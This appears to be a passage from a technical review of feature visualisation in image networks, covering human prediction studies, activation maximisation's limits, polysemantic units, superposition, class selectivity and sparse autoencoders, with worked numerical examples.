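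In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer is about 26 above its own, so the transformer is ahead by this measure.

A program can also do well at this task without any information about the unit itself. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look to people. The program selects the new photograph that looks more like the exciting references and less like the others. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for whole networks. They used it, mainly with dataset examples, to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and found that more accurate networks tended to score lower. The close match with human scores makes the program a cheap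 substitute for human participants, but also suggests that people may solve the task largely by matching appearances.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in words. The researchers tested six vision transformers and analysed answers from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained with labels. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located these least accurately and agreed least about what they were. Pictures can therefore make people more confident that they understand a feature than their predictions justify. The study doesn't show how much the synthesised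 pictures helped, because participants always saw them together with dataset examples and maps of where the feature responded.

Newer synthesis methods make pictures that people find easier to name. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to describe class pictures in a few words. Their descriptions of pictures from VITAL, one of the newer methods, were much closer to the true class names than their descriptions of other methods' pictures. Participants also thought VITAL's pictures of inner units looked more like the image patches that excited those units. But VITAL uses such patches to build its pictures, so some resemblance is guaranteed. Naming a picture is also easier than predicting how a unit will respond to a new photograph.

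### Does the network process pictures as it processes photographs?

If a synthesised picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats throughout the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in InceptionV1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and synthesised ten pictures for the output unit of each class. They used output units because the class each one should respond to is known.

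For each layer, they compared the activations from two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the activations and not on their sizes. Suppose four units respond to one image with 9, 5, 2 and 0, and to another with 40, 10, 12 and 1. The order is the same except that the second and third units have swapped places. With d for the difference between a unit's two ranks and n for the number of units, the correlation is

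1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Geirhos and colleagues computed this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for pictures paired with photographs of their own class. They then put the last result on a scale set by the other two:

scaled similarity = (r<sub>picture</sub> − r<sub>different</sub>) / (r<sub>same</sub> − r<sub>different</sub>)

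The scaled similarity is 1 if a picture is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 if it is only as similar to them as photographs of other classes are. For example, if the correlations are r<sub>same</sub> = 0.5, r<sub>different</sub> = 0.3 and r<sub>picture</sub> = 0.35, the scaled similarity is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. In those earlier layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a synthesised cat. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some of the rise in the late layers is expected because the search directly maximises a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how networks process natural images.

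That conclusion may be too strong if a picture is meant to isolate a single feature. Suppose a layer has 100 units, five of which detect parts of aeroplanes. A photograph of an aeroplane and a synthesised picture both excite these five more than any others, but the other 95 rank in unrelated orders because the photograph also contains sky and a runway. The rank correlation is then only about 0.14. Two photographs of different classes could easily have a higher correlation, because most photographs share some properties, such as smooth backgrounds. The synthesised picture would then score below 0.

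Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in its low-level features, but argue that it should resemble them in the layers that respond to parts and other complex patterns. This is reasonable for the class pictures they tested, which should contain the main features of the class. They didn't apply the check to units inside the network, and it would be less reasonable for a unit that responds only to fur. A more direct test would switch off the units that contribute most to a photograph's class score and see whether the picture's score falls too.

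The scale also doesn't show how large the differences are. Geirhos and colleagues left out a few layers where same-class and different-class photographs differed by less than 0.01 in correlation. In a layer just above that limit, the full range from 0 to 1 represents a tiny difference in the activations.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes pictures that do much better on a similar check. The method starts from a photograph x<sub>0</sub> instead of noise and maximises

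f(x) − λ|h(x) − h(x<sub>0</sub>)|

where f is the unit's response and h is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the new image close to the photograph in the way the early layer represents it. For class units, the resulting images were on average even more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. With λ = 0, this similarity was lost.

Much of the similarity comes from the method, because each image starts as a photograph and the penalty keeps it near one. The method can also add things that weren't there. When the researchers used it to strengthen the "school bus" unit's response to a photograph of an iguana, the image changed a lot, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. They recommend mapping where the unit responds to the original photograph, so that viewers can tell which changes strengthen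 something already present.

### What the highest and lowest responses leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also argue mathematically that even a perfect search finds only the images with the highest and lowest responses, and these don't determine the response to any other image. For example, if an "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, the units f(x) = x and g(x) = x<sup>10</sup> both have their lowest response, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. Activation maximisation therefore gives the same pictures for both. But at x = 0.8, f responds strongly (0.8) and g hardly responds (0.11).

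The proof uses an even sharper contrast between two functions made of straight pieces. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, and the other rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there:

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| x<sup>10</sup> | 0 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Late rise, 2 relu(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Early rise, 2 relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

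At x = 0.5, the last two functions give 0 and 1. Any prediction based only on the extremes must be the same for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than that, so knowing where the extremes are gives no guaranteed improvement. (The flat parts mean that several images tie for the highest or lowest response, but a very slight slope would break the ties and hardly change the values at 0.5.)

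The theorem covers whole families of functions, including all neural networks. For any function in the family and any rule that predicts responses from the extremes, the family contains another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. A second theorem shows that we can't even reliably predict from the extremes whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

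Even if a unit is known to be a plain weighted sum of two or more inputs, its minimum and maximum values and the images that produce them don't determine its response to other images. For example, with two pixels between 0 and 1, both x<sub>1</sub> and 1 − x<sub>2</sub> have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

A limit on how quickly a unit's response can change does help. If the slope is never steeper than 1.5 and the response is 1 at x = 1, the response at x = 0.8 must be at least 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7. That rules out x<sup>10</sup>, which has a slope of 10 at x = 1. But adversarial examples show that real networks can be extremely steep, so they may not satisfy a limit low enough to be useful.

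The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that misleading functions exist in each family, but not that training tends to produce them. Geirhos and colleagues say their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. Borowski and colleagues' participants scored 82%, so for many units, people's guesses from the pictures are right at least for extreme photographs. This is compatible with the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee that such guesses will be right. The near-chance results for slightly less extreme photographs are closer to what misleading functions would produce, although poor pictures could also have caused them.

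Geirhos and colleagues found some evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. They roughly measured a unit's simplicity by how straight a path the search takes when it starts from a photograph that already excites the unit. Units with straighter paths tended to have higher human scores in data from the 2023 study, though the correlation was modest (0.36 in absolute value).

The same argument applies to dataset examples if we look only at the images that activate a unit most strongly, since its five or ten strongest responses don't determine how it responds to other images either. But we can also sample photographs from the whole range of a unit's responses. Cammarata did this and found that curve unit 379 responds weakly to images without a visible curve, which pictures of the unit's maximum could not have revealed.

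### Finding hypotheses and testing them

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and should be one tool among several. Defenders of the method use a picture to form a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, then test it with dataset examples and with experiments that change the image or the network. Geirhos and colleagues similarly consider the pictures suitable for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses, but not for confirmatory work, which tests them.

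Dataset examples and synthesised pictures can each mislead on their own. Dataset examples alone might have made curve unit 379 look like a clock detector, and a single synthesised picture made the fur unit look like a detector for dogs' heads. Other evidence corrected the first impression in both cases.

Checking a hypothesis only against another picture of the same kind may miss a fault that both pictures share, such as a pattern that the image prior added. Someone can also edit a network so that its pictures change completely while its behaviour on natural images stays almost the same. Anyone inspecting a network that another company trained therefore has particular reason to test its responses to photographs directly.

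The prediction studies don't show how useful the pictures are for exploration. They measure how well people with no other evidence can guess a unit's response, whereas a researcher needs an idea worth testing and can discard several wrong ones. A study of exploration could give synthesised pictures to one group of researchers and dataset examples to another, then test both groups' hypotheses with the same experiments. If the first group's hypotheses passed more often, or included correct ones that the second group had missed, the pictures would be worth making even though photographs are better for prediction.

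## Is a single unit the right thing to visualise?

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, foxes and car bodies. Units that respond strongly to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* takes such units as a sign that single units may not be the right parts of a network to study.

Besides hiding a polysemantic unit's weaker patterns, activation maximisation can blend the patterns together. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes units in fully connected layers that often gave the same hybrid picture, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, wherever the search started. This can happen when a unit adds up its inputs. If f(x) = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and the image has a length of at most 1, the image that maximises f is (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of both patterns, and the search reaches it from any starting image. The picture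 doesn't show whether the unit needs both patterns together or responds to each one alone.

### Units as axes

At one position in an image, a layer's responses form a list h with one number per unit. This list is a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a list of weights v, and its response to an image is the weighted sum v · h. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers can visualise any direction by finding an image that maximises v · h instead of one unit's response. For example, adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics produced a picture of a black-and-white mosaic.

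Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that single units are no more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activation space. They chose random directions v in AlexNet and in a network for handwritten digits, and found the images whose activations h gave the highest v · h. These images seemed to have as much in common as the top images for single units.

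Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because far fewer concepts had a detector after they mixed AlexNet's units at random. When they rotated the axes gradually, the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of this work, adds that the best single unit matched most concepts better than the best mixture did. *Feature Visualization* takes a middle position, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

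The two groups used different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the direction v weights a dog unit by 0.8 and a wheel unit by 0.6, and each unit's response can reach 10. The best photographs of dogs score 8 and the best photographs of wheels score 6, so the top images may all show dogs. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, so v would have seemed to detect dogs. Bau and colleagues compared a larger set of strong responses, which could include many wheels, with labelled pixels.

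ReLU also gives us a reason to expect units to be special. It acts on each unit separately, so it treats the axes differently from other directions. For example, it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). But if we first rotate (2, −1) by 90 degrees to get (1, 2), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (2, −1) again. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. The lists of numbers that a transformer passes from block to block have no privileged basis, so we have less reason to visualise their individual entries. The same difference may explain why Ghiasi and colleagues got clear pictures for feed-forward units but mostly noise for the numbers used in attention.

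Training settings also affect how many units match a labelled concept. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) added dropout to AlexNet's fifth layer. Far fewer of that layer's units matched a concept, although the network's accuracy was only 2% lower.

### How three features fit into two units

A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks represent more than n features in such a layer by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

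Suppose a layer with two units represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (0.5, 0.87), car = (0.5, −0.87), tree = (−1, 0)

The first unit responds with 0.5 to a cat and with 0.5 to a car, so it is polysemantic. We measure how much "cat" an activation contains by multiplying it by the cat direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. For an image of a car, this gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 even though there is no cat, and this unwanted contribution is called interference.

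| Features present | Activation | Readings for cat, car, tree | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | (0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cat and car | (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, each reading is half its correct size. When all three are present at equal strength, the activation is the same as for an image with none of them, so no method can use it to tell the two cases apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this last point about this arrangement.

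Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. If three features each appear independently in 5% of images, only about 5% of the images with any of them have more than one. If each appears in half of all images, the figure is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x and recover it as relu(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b). One network had to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and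 colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

Polysemantic units alone don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first unit responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere, and there are no more features than units.

Superposition can also make the results of a linear probe misleading. Suppose a layer has only one unit, which responds with +1 to one feature and −1 to another. ReLU can recover both features unless they occur together. A linear probe explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, so a poor probe result doesn't show that the layer lacks a feature.

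### Does a clear picture mean that a unit matters?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that strongly prefer one class are especially important to a network. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>other</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>other</sub>)

where μ<sub>max</sub> is its average response to its favourite class and μ<sub>other</sub> is its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5.

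Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time by setting their responses to zero. In a residual network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting others. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, deleting selective units tended to do less damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. They warn that methods based on selective units, including activation maximisation, may be misleading.

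Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that average accuracy hides the damage to particular classes. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points. More than half of the units in the fifth layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points when deleted.

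With 365 classes, the worst drop will look large partly by chance. But deleting random directions caused smaller worst-case drops than deleting units, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect. More selective units also tended to cause larger worst-case drops.

Deletion has another limit. If several units carry the same information, removing one does little damage, even if the network depends on that information. It also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training, using the loss

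cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity during training. In an 18-layer residual network trained on small ImageNet pictures, this reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, it cut selectivity about 20-fold and lowered accuracy by about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

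Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from units to other directions. They searched for the directions with the highest selectivity and found that a stronger penalty reduced selectivity there too, except in the last two convolutional layers. In those layers, the networks may have kept class information in combinations of units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring".

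Later work found that the importance of class-selective units can change during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then soon fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start harmed the final network, but starting the same penalty after one epoch had little effect. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units found in these layers after training are left over from its early stage. Throughout training, deleting selective units from the last group of layers did more damage than deleting random ones.

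None of these experiments measures how clear a unit's picture is. A curve unit whose activation averages 10 for clocks and 8 for other classes has a selectivity of only 0.11, but its picture may still be clear. Morcos and colleagues note that their results may not extend to selectivity for features rather than classes. The experiments do show that a recognisable picture doesn't establish that a unit matters, and that a fair test has to look at individual classes as well as the average.

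### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features lie along directions that don't match the units, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of a layer's activations, without labels. For each activation h, it computes

z = relu(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the learned directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and z contains the strength of each one. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

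|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> |z<sub>i</sub>|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second favours explanations that use few directions, and λ sets its weight. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise the program could reduce the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

In the three-feature example, an image of a cat gives the activation (0.5, 0.87). The two unit axes can reconstruct it with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. The cat direction reconstructs it with a strength of 1, so the penalty favours that direction. But if cats and cars always appeared together, the penalty would favour reconstructing (1, 0) with a single direction of strength 1, rather than with separate cat and car directions whose strengths total 2. The directions therefore depend on the images used to train the autoencoder, as well as on the network.

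The penalty also weakens the measured responses. If a feature with true strength t occurs alone, the loss is (t − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = t − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0.

### What the directions show in vision models

InceptionV1's curve units leave gaps at some angles. Liv Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve features that fill gaps. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic units into features with clearer meanings.

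In their 2026 study of DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues used a transcoder to find features. A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what part of a network computes. The pictures of one feature suggested wings, and those of another suggested hearts. People rated how clearly each set of pictures shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The sampled pictures averaged 2.92, and MACO's pictures of the same features averaged 1.92. How interpretable a direction seems therefore depends a lot on the method used to visualise it.

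Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the classifier in an 18-layer residual network. The network sorted photographs into ten categories, and each category mostly had one dominant feature. The picture for one feature had the texture of a golf ball. The close match between features and categories is partly due to the choice of layer, because a layer just before the classifier has to separate the categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, more features were shared between categories.

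### What remains to be tested

Visualising a direction instead of a unit still requires a picture and a label, which can mislead in the same ways. Zhou and colleagues generated four images to excite one DINOv3 feature, steering them more and more strongly towards a text description. The images changed a great deal, but the feature's responses stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A strong response to an image that fits a label is therefore weak evidence for the label.

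The learned directions may also not be the ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several. They also cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore needs a comparison with such a baseline.

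Flovik tested the causal role of directions by changing the classifier's weights. If c<sub>j</sub> is the entry of the chosen direction for unit j, suppressing the direction changes the weight w<sub>ij</sub> from unit j to class i into

w<sub>ij</sub> × max(0, 1 − α|c<sub>j</sub>|)

Suppressing the main church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other categories. Another feature responded to towers on both churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network could also recognise churches by other features. The images that activated the tower feature most strongly would not have revealed this difference on their own.

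This edit doesn't completely isolate a direction, because it weakens the units that the direction uses. In the three-feature example, the cat and car directions have entries of the same size, so suppressing one would weaken the other equally. In Flovik's experiments, the side effects were small with ten categories and larger with 100.

The effect of a direction can also depend on its strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling a layer's activations can switch later units on or off. If a later unit computes relu(z − 1), where z is the direction's strength, it outputs 0 when z is 0.5 and 1 when z is 2. A causal test at one strength may therefore give a different result from a test at another.
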